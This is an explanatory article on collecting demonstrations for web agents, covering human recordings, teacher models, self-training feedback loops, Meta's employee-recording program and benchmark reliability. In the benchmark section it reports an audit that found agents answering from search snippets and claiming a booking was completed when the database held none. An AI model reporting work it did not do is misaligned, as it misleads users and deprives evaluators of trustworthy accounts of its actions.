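# Collecting demonstrations for web agents, and the risks of training agents on their own output

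## What a web agent is and how it learns from demonstrations

A web agent is an AI model that operates websites on a user's behalf. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it finishes the task or reaches its step limit. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues divide such a system into a large language model and a harness, the code that feeds the model its input, carries out its actions and calls it again. The model learns which actions to take largely from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another model carrying out tasks. People once made most of these recordings, but models now make many of them. Some agents also train on their own earlier attempts, so an agent's faults can enter the data used to train its successor.

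### Observing, reasoning and acting

Suppose a user wants the price of the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver, leaving on March 12 and returning on March 16. The harness opens a flight-search site and passes the model an observation of the page. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, usually called a thought, and then one action. The harness performs the action in a browser, and the page that results is the next observation. Some of the steps might look like this:

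| Step | Page | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty search form | The origin comes first. | Click the "From" box |
| 2 | Cursor in the "From" box | Enter the city. | Type "Boston" |
| 5 | Both cities filled in | The dates are missing. | Click the "Departure" box |
| 6 | Calendar open at January | March is two months ahead. | Click the "next month" arrow |
| 13 | List of results | Some of these have stopovers. | Click the "Nonstop" filter |
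| 14 | Nonstop flights, cheapest first | The top fare is 214 dollars. | Report "214 dollars" to the user |

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, wrote the loop down formally for an early agent of this kind. At step $t$ the model $\mathcal{M}$ receives a context $c_t$ and produces an output $a_t$, and the environment $\mathcal{E}$ (the browser and the website) returns a new observation:

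$$c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t,I),\qquad a_t=\mathcal{M}(c_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=\mathcal{E}(o_t,a_t)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction and the $o$'s are observations. Each output $a_t$ splits into a thought $s_t$ and an executable action $\hat a_t$. Pages take up a lot of context, so in practice the harness trims it. He and colleagues kept only the three latest observations but every past thought and action, so the thoughts also serve as memory. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) released an agent together with its training data. They saw the model write down headlines in its thoughts while it scrolled through a news page, though it did not do so reliably.

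### What the agent sees and what it can do

A page can reach the model as HTML, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. HTML is the source code from which the browser draws the page. The departure box in the flight example might look like this, much simplified:

```
<div class="Qx7 date-wrap" data-v="31">
  <label for="dep-1">Departure</label>
  <input id="dep-1" type="text" role="combobox"
         aria-expanded="false" placeholder="Add date">
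  <button class="ic-2"><svg>...</svg></button>
</div>
```

The accessibility tree is a text description of the page's elements that browsers maintain for screen readers. In roughly the notation of *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the same box shrinks to two lines:

```
[41] combobox 'Departure', clickable, visible
[42] button '', clickable, visible
```

The tree can be much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. But the tree's quality depends on how carefully the developer built the page. A sighted person can tell from its icon that button 42 opens the calendar, but the tree has no name for it. Such gaps are common. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) puts the share of elements that need a description and have none at about 43 percent in the newer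 corpus of interface recordings it covers, and at 73 percent for input controls. The 43 percent is somewhat too high because it includes some decorative elements that need no description.

A screenshot shows the model what a person would see, including details such as a calendar icon, but the model must then read text from pixels and point at the right spot. Gupta and colleagues chose screenshots because page code varies between sites and breaks with small updates, and because one accessibility tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. An agent built by He and colleagues used screenshots with numbered boxes drawn around the clickable elements. It completed 59.1 percent of its test tasks, against 40.1 percent when it had only the tree. The best text format also depends on the model. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), the more capable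 proprietary models did better with HTML than with the tree, while weaker open models often did worse.

A web agent chooses from a small set of actions. MolmoWeb has 13: go to an address, click, drag, scroll the page, scroll at a given point, hover, type text, press a key, go back, open a tab, switch tabs, wait, and send the user a message. The format of an action depends on what the agent observes. An agent that reads the tree can output "click 41", whereas MolmoWeb outputs a pair of coordinates between 0 and 100. A harness can translate the first format into the second, and Gupta and colleagues used this to turn recordings from an agent that read only the tree into training data for an agent that sees only screenshots.

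### From a recording to a training loss

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt:

$$\tau=(I,\;o_1,s_1,\hat a_1,\;o_2,s_2,\hat a_2,\;\dots,\;o_T,s_T,\hat a_T)$$

It becomes a demonstration when someone uses it as an example to imitate. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that already handles language and images and trains it further to reproduce the thoughts and actions in a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations. Write $y_t$ for the string of tokens that spells out $s_t$ and $\hat a_t$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss small:

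$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{j=1}^{|y_t|}\log p_\theta\!\left(y_{t,j}\mid c_t,\,y_{t,<j}\right)$$

The loss adds a penalty for each token in the demonstrator's output, based on the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The instruction and the pages appear only after the bar, as conditions, so the model is not penalized for failing to predict what a website will show next. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Microsoft's Mage team (2026) trained a computer-use agent this way. They split each trajectory into single turns and applied the loss only to the next response, which contained the reasoning, a one-line summary and the action.

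The formula has no term for whether the agent found the flight, so a demonstration that picks the wrong month influences the parameters as strongly as one that picks the right month. Developers therefore use a verifier, a program or model that judges success, to check demonstrations before training on them. The contexts $c_t$ also come from pages that the demonstrator reached, but the trained agent will reach pages that the demonstrator didn't.

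### Why the web does not supply demonstrations

Language models learned to write from text that people had already published, but people don't publish the clicks they make when booking a flight. At best, a company keeps those clicks in private logs, without the visitor's goal or a picture of each page. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of web agents from Microsoft, states that such data is not freely available on the internet and that human demonstrations are too slow and expensive to collect in the amounts needed.

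Demonstrations also go out of date in a way that most text does not. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection of human demonstrations, and found that 47 percent had become impossible or had reference trajectories that no longer matched the site.

### How small errors compound

If the flight task needs 20 steps and any wrong step ruins it, an agent that takes the right action 98 percent of the time succeeds with probability $0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$. Twenty steps is realistic, since the human recordings in MolmoWeb's data are about that long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that an agent with accuracy $p$ per step completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, which falls to a level $s$ after roughly $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. At 98 percent accuracy, an agent has even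 odds on a task of about 34 steps. At 99 percent the figure is about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds.

The rule assumes that every step is equally risky, regardless of earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects itself. A web agent can often press "back", so 67 percent is too pessimistic. But one error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. It is doubtful that the one-sentence thoughts of a small web agent give the same protection. Gupta and colleagues saw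 MolmoWeb keep clicking the same spot or scrolling after the action had already failed. When they added some randomness to its choice of tokens, its success rate on one benchmark rose from 61.4 to 68.5 percent.

Imitation adds a difficulty of its own, which Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put into a theorem. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total expected cost when a learner $\pi$ acts for $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert it imitates. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$, measured on the situations the expert encounters. Then

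$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake. The other comes from the steps that follow, because the mistake may take the learner to a page that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound. With $T=20$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound is 8 extra mistakes, compared with only 0.4 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

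This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and those answers are added to the training data. With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. On a website, $u$ is small for a click that the back button can undo and large for a payment.

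Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later showed that the quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from recordings. They analyzed the logarithmic loss, which fine-tuning also uses. If the expert is deterministic, the learner uses the same policy at every step, and the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed need not grow with the length of the task. A task that ends in a single success or failure meets the reward condition. The simplest form of the result also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. This assumption is doubtful when a small model working from screenshots imitates a far larger one that read the accessibility tree, so the theorem is less reassuring for web agents than its title suggests.

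### Three sources of demonstrations, and one loop

Demonstrations can come from people, from a stronger teacher model, or from the agent itself. Gupta and colleagues combined recordings of crowdworkers with a larger number of trajectories from model-driven agents. Awadallah and colleagues used a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to train student models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In self-training, the agent attempts many tasks, a verifier picks out the attempts that seem to have worked, and the agent or its next version trains on those.

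Only self-training inherently forms a feedback loop. A crowdworker who overlooks the "Nonstop" filter adds one bad example to the data, but the agent's later behavior does not make other crowdworkers more likely to overlook it. A teacher model passes its habits to every student, but it is not trained on the students' output. If the agent itself tends to skip the filter and the verifier does not detect this, the next version learns the omission as correct procedure and then produces the training data for the version after that. Over many rounds, the agent's output can also become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse.

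Like DAgger, self-training covers the pages the agent actually reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, but no expert supplies the right action on those pages.

A teacher can also become part of a loop if a student becomes the next teacher or if the teacher trains on its students' output. The Mage team used a weaker form of feedback. They measured where their student was failing and generated more tasks of that kind, while keeping the teacher's harness fixed. The student's weaknesses then affected which tasks entered the data, but the teacher still chose the actions.

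### Two benchmarks on live websites

Most of this research measures progress on the same two sets of tasks. WebVoyager, which He and colleagues published with their agent, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. It tests whether an agent can navigate a website to find an answer. A language model grades each attempt from the screenshots and the final answer, and in the original study its grades matched human grades 85.3 percent of the time.

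Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 websites and tests whether an agent can handle a wide range of sites and longer tasks. A task counts as easy if a person needs at most 5 steps, medium at 6 to 10, and hard at 11 or more. The verdicts of its automatic judge, WebJudge, match human judgments about 85 percent of the time. On the *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, the OSU NLP Group asks developers to start each task on the named site and not to train on the tasks.

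Online-Mind2Web is harder than WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that ran one Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51 percent of sampled WebVoyager tasks but 22 percent of sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 scores 86.6 percent on WebVoyager and 63.4 percent on Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5.4 reached 92.8 percent on Online-Mind2Web from screenshots alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Awadallah and colleagues measured 83 percent for the teacher they built on the same model, so scores depend on the harness and test conditions as well as the model.

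Scores from different papers are rarely based on the same tasks, because live sites change and some block automated visitors. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) dropped about 48 WebVoyager tasks and gave about 50 others new dates. In *Back to Basics* (2026), one agent scored 60.3 percent on all 643 tasks and 69.2 percent on the 536 that were not blocked or outdated.

Lenient grading may inflate the numbers further. The Mage team rebuilt the 15 WebVoyager sites offline, where they could check which pages an agent had visited and what was in the site's database. Five agents with published live scores scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on the rebuilt sites. The rebuilt sites may be harder in some ways, but the team's audit found agents that answered from search snippets or reported completing a booking that wasn't in the database. A judge that looked only at the last screenshot could not detect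 these failures.

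## Recording people at work in a browser

The most direct way to get a demonstration is to pay someone to do a task in a browser while software records it. The first collections were small. Mind2Web (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, and its demonstrations average 7.3 steps. In WebLINX (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024), one person gave instructions over several turns of conversation while another operated the site. OpenCUA (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 22,000 tasks in desktop software on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu.

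The human part of MolmoWeb's data is larger. Gupta and colleagues report 36,000 trajectories on about 1,100 websites, averaging 20.8 steps each. At that average, their total of 623,000 steps would imply about 30,000 trajectories, so the figures may come from different versions of the data. They also describe their method in enough detail to follow it from the assigned task to the finished trajectory.

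### From an assigned task to a finished trajectory

Gupta and colleagues supplied the tasks and the recording tool, an extension for the Chrome browser. Snorkel AI, a data company, managed the workers and checked their recordings. The worker sees the website on the left of the screen and the extension's panel on the right, which lists the instruction's subtasks in order. In one task, the worker goes to the Walgreens website, searches for coffee, filters for the Lavazza brand and store pickup, and opens the most relevant product. The worker ticks off each subtask and finishes by typing an answer or confirming that the task is done. If the site has no pickup filter, the worker makes the best attempt possible and leaves a note explaining what went wrong.

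Gupta and colleagues also used the ticks to cut the recordings into 116,000 shorter trajectories. These average 6.8 steps, and each shows a single skill, such as searching or filling in a form. A segment starts on the page where the previous one ended, so it resembles the response to a user's follow-up request.

While the worker browses, the extension stores timestamped events and screenshots. These are too fine-grained to train on directly, because typing one word produces a string of key events and one movement of a scroll wheel can produce many scroll events. Software therefore merges them into the agent's standard actions. For the flight search in the previous section, in a browser window of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the conversion might look like this:

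| Time (seconds) | Raw events | Standard action |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | Mouse button pressed and released at pixel (412, 318) | Click at (32.19, 44.17) |
| 4.02 to 5.31 | Keys for B, o, s, t, o, n | Type "Boston" |
| 7.90 to 8.44 | Five scroll events of 100 pixels each | Scroll down by 69 percent of the window's height |

The click coordinates are percentages of the window's width and height, so they don't depend on the size of the worker's screen.

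Matching each action to the right screenshot is harder. The model has to learn what to do from the page just before the action, but a worker who clicks quickly may act before the extension has captured that page. Gupta and colleagues told workers to wait until the page had loaded and the extension had taken its screenshot, or to take one by hand if it had not. The extension warned workers who went too fast. In OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues used an image from before the pointer began to move, because an image from the moment of the click shows the pointer already on the correct button, which gives away the answer.

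The merged record still lacks the thoughts that MolmoWeb writes before each action and an instruction that sounds like a user's. The workers did not write down their reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues had thoughts generated afterward. For the instructions, a language model rewrote each checklist at three levels of detail, the shortest of which gives only the goal, such as finding Lavazza coffee for pickup at Walgreens. During training, MolmoWeb receives either the checklist or one of the three rewrites, with the shortest used slightly more often. It therefore often learns to answer a brief request with clicks that a worker made while following step-by-step directions.

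Finally, a person reviews every trajectory to confirm that the worker completed the task and that the extension captured the screenshots and actions correctly. Trajectories that fail are revised or collected again. A recording with a long detour can pass both checks if the worker eventually completes the task.

Gupta and colleagues do not report what a demonstration cost, but a rough estimate is possible. They asked for tasks that a person could generally do in 5 to 10 minutes, so 36,000 recordings would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours. At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, each recording would cost 1.25 to 2.50 dollars, not counting the time spent training workers, reviewing their work and repeating failed attempts.

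### What goes wrong in human recordings

Gupta and colleagues found that their model learned less from human recordings than from trajectories that a model generated for the same tasks. They suggest several reasons but did not test each one separately.

People explore, especially on sites they don't know. A worker looking for flights might open a travel site's hotel page, realize the mistake and go back. The recording doesn't label which click was the mistake, so supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce both. The model shouldn't learn to click "Hotels" when it needs a flight, but learning to go back is useful, because it shows the model how to recover from a page that a perfect demonstration would never reach.

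Scrolling is another source of noise. The model-driven agents always scrolled by one window height, whereas people scrolled by varying amounts. The loss penalizes the model for failing to predict the exact amount, even when other amounts would have worked. If a worker is equally likely to choose any of ten distances and nothing on the page indicates which, the average penalty for that choice cannot fall below $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. For the same task, the penalty can fall almost to zero if the demonstrations come from an agent that always scrolls the same distance.

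Some of what people do well also gets lost when developers mix human and model-made data. Only the human recordings contained dragging and scrolling at a chosen point, which lets a person scroll through a list of filters without moving the whole page. A model trained on human data alone used both kinds of scrolling. Once Gupta and colleagues added model-made trajectories, it almost always scrolled the whole page.

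The thoughts are less reliable than the recorded clicks when a model writes them afterward. The model already knows the next action and can come up with a sensible reason for it, even if the worker clicked by accident. It can also miss the real reason, such as a price the worker remembered from two pages earlier. Gupta and colleagues saw MolmoWeb write thoughts that did not match its actions. In one case, it planned to type some text and press Enter, but only pressed Enter. Reconstructed reasoning could contribute to this mismatch, but most of MolmoWeb's full-task trajectories came from models, so it is not established that the human recordings caused it.

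The workers also differ from the people who will use the agent. A worker booking an imaginary trip has no budget or favorite airline and won't have to sit through a six-hour stopover. This probably affects what the agent learns about choosing a good result more than what it learns about operating a calendar. Gupta and colleagues hope that web agents will help people with disabilities or limited digital skills, and those users may phrase their requests quite differently from the paid workers.

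The prompts that generated many of the tasks ruled out logins and personal details such as addresses and credit card numbers. This protects the workers, but these recordings stop before the steps where an agent can do the most damage. For example, a worker who never enters a real card number cannot demonstrate when to ask the user before paying.

### Meta's recordings of its own employees

Companies can avoid some of these faults by recording people during their ordinary work. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software for this purpose, called the Model Capability Initiative, on their computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which draws on internal memos, the software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites and took occasional snapshots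 of the screen. Leistner (2026) reported in *Meta to track staff’s keystrokes and clicks to train its AI, report* that it covered several hundred websites, including Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, Slack and GitHub.

Meta's stated reason was that its models still struggled with basic operations such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman told Reuters that agents meant to help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them. In another memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a larger aim, in which agents would "primarily do the work" and employees would direct, review and help improve them. Meta was also planning to lay off 10 percent of its workforce, starting on May 20, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

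Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different argument for recording employees. In leaked audio quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he told them that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. MolmoWeb's experience gives this little support, because the faults that Gupta and colleagues describe come from unfamiliar sites, inconsistent habits and missing reasons, and more intelligent workers would not obviously avoid them. Employees' familiarity with the sites is a better argument, since an engineer who uses GitHub every day is unlikely to get lost there.

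Passive recordings of employees, however, lack the instruction, the start and end, and the reviewer's decision on success that come with a crowdworker's recording. Someone must work out afterward that, for example, the clicks between 10:04 and 10:11 were an attempt to find a bug report, and whether the employee found it.

Employees resisted the program from the start because they could not opt out. More than 1,600 of them signed a petition against it in May, according to WIRED, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) later put the number at more than 1,800. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time during sensitive tasks. They could also ask for a permanent exclusion, but Hale thought it unlikely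 that Meta would grant every request (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026). Opponents responded that Meta should scrap the program entirely.

The petition had warned of breaches and unauthorized disclosure. On June 22 an internal security notice reported that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone at the company. According to documents that WIRED saw, the tables held full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. Quartz (2026), citing one employee, reported that they also held personal tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly, but Bosworth admitted that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. The company announced the same day that it would pause the program, according to Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data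 security issues* (2026).

The program was still suspended in mid-September. According to Business Standard, Meta told reporters that it had not permanently canceled the program and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether such data improves an agent.

### Consent, and the other people on the screen

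A crowdworker agrees to record one task at a time and can close the extension afterward. An employee has less freedom to refuse an employer, even when a program is officially optional. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, says that companies tend to try out more intrusive data collection on the workers with the least power. Meta's engineers are not among those workers, but it still took a petition and a security failure to stop the recording.

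Workers in the United States have little legal protection from this kind of recording. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on worker surveillance and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said that European law would probably prohibit monitoring like Meta's. German courts, for example, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. A company that follows these rules will collect data that overrepresents the websites and habits of countries where such surveillance is legal.

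Consent also depends on what happens to the recordings later. Meta promised to use the data only for training models and never for performance reviews. Once the tables were open to the whole company, keeping that promise depended on everyone who could read them. Mion (2026) reported in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* that 26 employees sued Meta in July, alleging that it used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target workers on medical or parental leave for layoffs. The allegations do not establish that recordings from the Model Capability Initiative played any part, but they show why a worker might not be satisfied with a promise about how recordings will be used.

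Keystrokes are a particular problem because they can reveal more than the screen does. A login page displays a password as dots, but a keystroke log records the actual characters unless the software filters them out. It also records text that someone typed into a message and deleted before sending. A trajectory needs only the final text in ordinary fields, so a recorder designed for demonstrations can discard much of what a general keystroke logger keeps.

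The recordings also capture other people's information. A snapshot of a Slack window shows what colleagues wrote, and a LinkedIn page shows the career of someone who may never have heard of the program. The person being recorded cannot consent for them. Employees who opt out still appear on the screens of colleagues who are being recorded. The pause button protects third parties only if the person being recorded notices that someone else's information is about to appear and remembers to press it.

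Keeping private accounts out of the tasks, as Gupta and colleagues did in many of theirs, is a more reliable protection. The screenshots still show names on public pages, such as those of product reviewers. Because MolmoWeb's training data is public, anyone can copy these screenshots, and a person who later deletes a review from the original site has no practical way to remove it from every copy. Excluding private accounts also leaves out tasks that some agents will need to learn, such as handling a user's email. Recording email tasks without exposing real correspondents requires invented accounts filled with invented messages.

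### Rebuilding demonstrations from instructional videos

Many people already record themselves using software and publish the recordings as tutorials. These videos show real workflows in applications that few crowdworkers know, and the instructor has chosen what to show. But a video contains only images and sound, so the actions that a model should imitate have to be inferred.

In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find demonstrations in online videos for agents that operate desktop software as well as websites. They search YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for the names of more than 650 applications, combined with words such as "tutorial" and "how to". After removing duplicates and advertising, they transcribe the speech with timestamps. A capable model, which they call the annotator, then scores each video from 0 to 5 on whether it shows an interaction clearly enough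 for someone to reconstruct it step by step.

The annotator then cuts the video into separate tasks. It drops greetings, slides and shots of the presenter talking. For each remaining stretch, it infers the goal from the narration and on-screen changes, and this goal serves as the instruction that the video lacks.

Next comes the search for individual actions, which uses two kinds of evidence. Software splits the transcript at words like "then" and "next" and looks for verbs such as "click" or "drag". This gives a set of times $t_i^{\text{sem}}$ at which the narrator mentions an action. A second program compares successive frames and notes the times $t_j^{\text{vis}}$ at which the picture changes sharply, as it does when a menu opens. A pair becomes a candidate action if the two times lie within a window $T$ of each other:

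$$C=\{(t_i^{\text{sem}},t_j^{\text{vis}}):\ |t_i^{\text{sem}}-t_j^{\text{vis}}|\le T\}$$

Suppose the narrator says "now click Insert" 41.0 seconds into the video and a menu opens at 42.3 seconds. A rule that matches speech to screen changes within 2 seconds would pair the two. It would discard a pop-up advertisement at 50 seconds that the narrator ignores, because nothing in the transcript matches it. The rule also misses real actions, such as a keyboard shortcut that the narrator uses without comment, or a click that comes five seconds after its explanation.

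The annotator therefore checks the candidate actions against the transcript and the frames before and after each one. It can add, remove, split or merge actions. It then fills in the details, including the coordinates of each click and any typed text. A last pass removes duplicates and cuts the sequence wherever the video jumps.

These details are still estimates. In MolmoWeb's recordings, the browser reports the exact pixel of a click, while here a model infers the position from a compressed image in which the pointer may be small or hidden. Only the effect of a keyboard shortcut is visible, and several actions could have produced the same effect. The video also lacks the accessibility tree and page code, so an agent that works from text cannot use it directly.

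Editing removes other things a learner would need. Presenters tend to cut the wait for a slow page and the wrong turn they took on the first attempt. They often begin with the software installed, the account logged in and a suitable file open. Tutorials therefore contain far fewer detours than crowdworkers' recordings, which leaves less to imitate by mistake but also fewer examples of recovery. People also tend to make tutorials about operations that need explaining, so few probably cover everyday errands.

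Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstructed trajectories may contain errors and may not match what happens when someone carries out the actions in the target software. For example, a button may have moved since the video was filmed, or a step may depend on a file that viewers don't have. The researchers therefore use the videos mainly as a source of realistic tasks, which agents then attempt in working software as part of a larger training cycle. The people in the videos still supply the goals and the general procedure, while a model produces the trajectories by carrying out actions in the software.

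## Choosing the websites and writing the tasks

Every demonstration starts with a website and a task. A corpus of 200,000 demonstrations needs more tasks than a research team can write by hand, so models now write most of them and software picks most of the sites. The choice of sites and tasks limits what an agent can learn. For example, if no task involves changing a delivery address, no demonstration will show how to do it, however large the corpus is.

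### Four ways to obtain a task

The simplest way to write tasks is to tell a model about a site and ask what a user might want to do there. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a system that gives the model only the site's address. For Adobe's font library, the model proposed browsing for fonts suitable for a children's book. Awadallah and colleagues instead explore each site automatically first and store a summary of its content, features and structure. Their model then writes tasks from that summary.

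Tasks can also come from tutorials. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTrek, a system that collects tutorial text from the web and turns it into task descriptions. An agent then carries out the steps on the site while a verifier checks the result. One task is to search for family events in Miami on the ticket site SeatGeek and expand the results. Like instructional videos, written tutorials supply realistic goals but can be out of date, and many sites have none.

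An agent can also explore a site before its task is written. In NNetNav, a language model explores a site for several steps, then a labeling model writes an instruction that fits those steps, such as to find event spaces in San Francisco. OS-Genesis works from a single random action, such as clicking "Sort" on a forum, which opens a menu. A model compares the page before and after the click and infers a larger task that could include it, such as finding the newest post about cameras. An agent then attempts that task.

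In *Explorer*, Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) have a model revise the task while attempting it. On Amazon's homepage, the model starts with the vague goal of finding today's deals. After each action it rewrites the task to fit what it has found, and the task eventually becomes proceeding to checkout for a particular Wi-Fi router at 36 percent off. The final task therefore refers to a product and a discount that exist. They estimate that a successful demonstration costs 28 cents, compared with 55 cents for AgentTrek and 85 cents for the human demonstrations in Mind2Web.

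### Picking sites from the open web

Two projects used Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, to reach far more sites than human collections such as Mind2Web. Trabucco and colleagues ranked its list of more than 300 million hosts by PageRank, which scores a site by the links pointing to it, and kept the top million. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then processed each address and either wrote a task of at most 20 words or returned "N/A". They instructed it to skip adult or harmful sites, sites that require an account, addresses not meant for human visitors, and any site whose safety was uncertain. It processed all the sites in 14 hours and rejected 85 percent of them, which left about 150,000.

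Trabucco and colleagues describe these 150,000 sites as judged safe, but the filter also removes harmless sites such as social networks. It makes mistakes as well. When the team tested it on 100 hand-picked sites, half of them unsuitable, Llama caught every unsuitable site but wrongly rejected about 15 of the 50 good ones, so only 77 percent of its rejections were correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 97 percent of the time, but the team used Llama for the full run because it was much cheaper.

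People could complete 75 percent of the tasks that Llama proposed for another 100 sites from their addresses alone, compared with 54 percent of the tasks that human annotators wrote. The gap was widest on obscure sites, which the annotators didn't know. But some of InSTA's tasks are vague, such as viewing a design studio's latest fabrics, and vague tasks are easier to complete.

Tang and colleagues also drew addresses from Common Crawl. They discarded addresses that did not load or led only to files, and pages that were nearly empty. They also removed sites that appear in benchmarks, sensitive sites, and any site their own machines could not open. For each remaining page, a model used the screenshot and accessibility tree to propose three tasks, then chose the one that seemed most doable. Agents then made 203,238 attempts, each on a different website. After filtering and sampling, the training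 set has 200,000 single steps, or about 20,000 trajectories by the paper's count, so the trained model probably saw closer to 20,000 sites than 200,000.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the source of the data mattered by training two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, one on BrowserForge data and one on existing open-source web trajectories. The samples were equally large, and both copies made the same number of passes over them. They then tested both on Multimodal-Mind2Web, which compares each predicted action with a human recording. The copy trained on BrowserForge data got 41.33 percent of the steps right, compared with 32.74 percent for the copy trained on open-source data.

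Tang and colleagues credit both the variety of sites and their cleaning of the data, but the comparison cannot separate the two, partly because a stronger model had rewritten the reasoning in the BrowserForge data into one consistent style. A separate test on Online-Mind2Web suggests that cleaning matters a great deal. The model scored 33.3 percent with fully cleaned data and 31.0 percent without the rewriting. With no cleaning it scored 24.0 percent, slightly below the 25.7 percent it scored before any of this training, so a wide choice of sites did not help by itself. It is also unclear how much either data set improved the model's step accuracy, because the paper gives the starting level as 38.2 percent in one place and 23.11 percent in another.

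### Tasks that do not fit the site

A model that sees one click and its result has to guess what the rest of the site offers. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OS-Genesis therefore often generates tasks that refer to things that don't exist, such as a menu option the site doesn't have. An agent cannot complete such a task, so either the attempt is wasted or a verifier accepts it by mistake.

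Explorer avoids this by adapting the task to the site, but then the early steps may not fit the final task. If the agent opens a page of headphones before settling on the router, the finished demonstration pairs an instruction about a router with clicks on headphones. Wang, Liang and colleagues rebuilt Explorer and ran it on sites that require logins, which the original system did not handle. It changed the task an average of 8.6 times per attempt, and 68.3 percent of attempts exceeded the 30-step limit. In Pahuja and colleagues' own run, 94,000 of 175,000 attempts succeeded, so the problem may be less severe on ordinary public sites.

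Many generated tasks are also shallow. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the text snippets from a Google search, not the websites themselves. The model answered 95 percent of AgentTrek's look-up tasks and all of NNetNav's. AgentTrek's tasks also used only 20.2 percent of the main pages on espn.com, and NNetNav's used 24.3 percent of those on underarmour.com. One site per system is weak evidence, but a plausible explanation for the low coverage is that models tend to follow the most obvious path, such as opening product pages, and miss features such as a rewards program.

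InSTA's tasks have a similar weakness. In *AgentSynth* (2025), GPT-4.1 completed 40 percent of a sample of them, but only 12.9 percent of the longer tasks that the researchers made by combining them.

### How SynthAgent and AutoSurfer improve the tasks

Researchers tested both systems on WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites that they can run on their own machines. The sites include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site.

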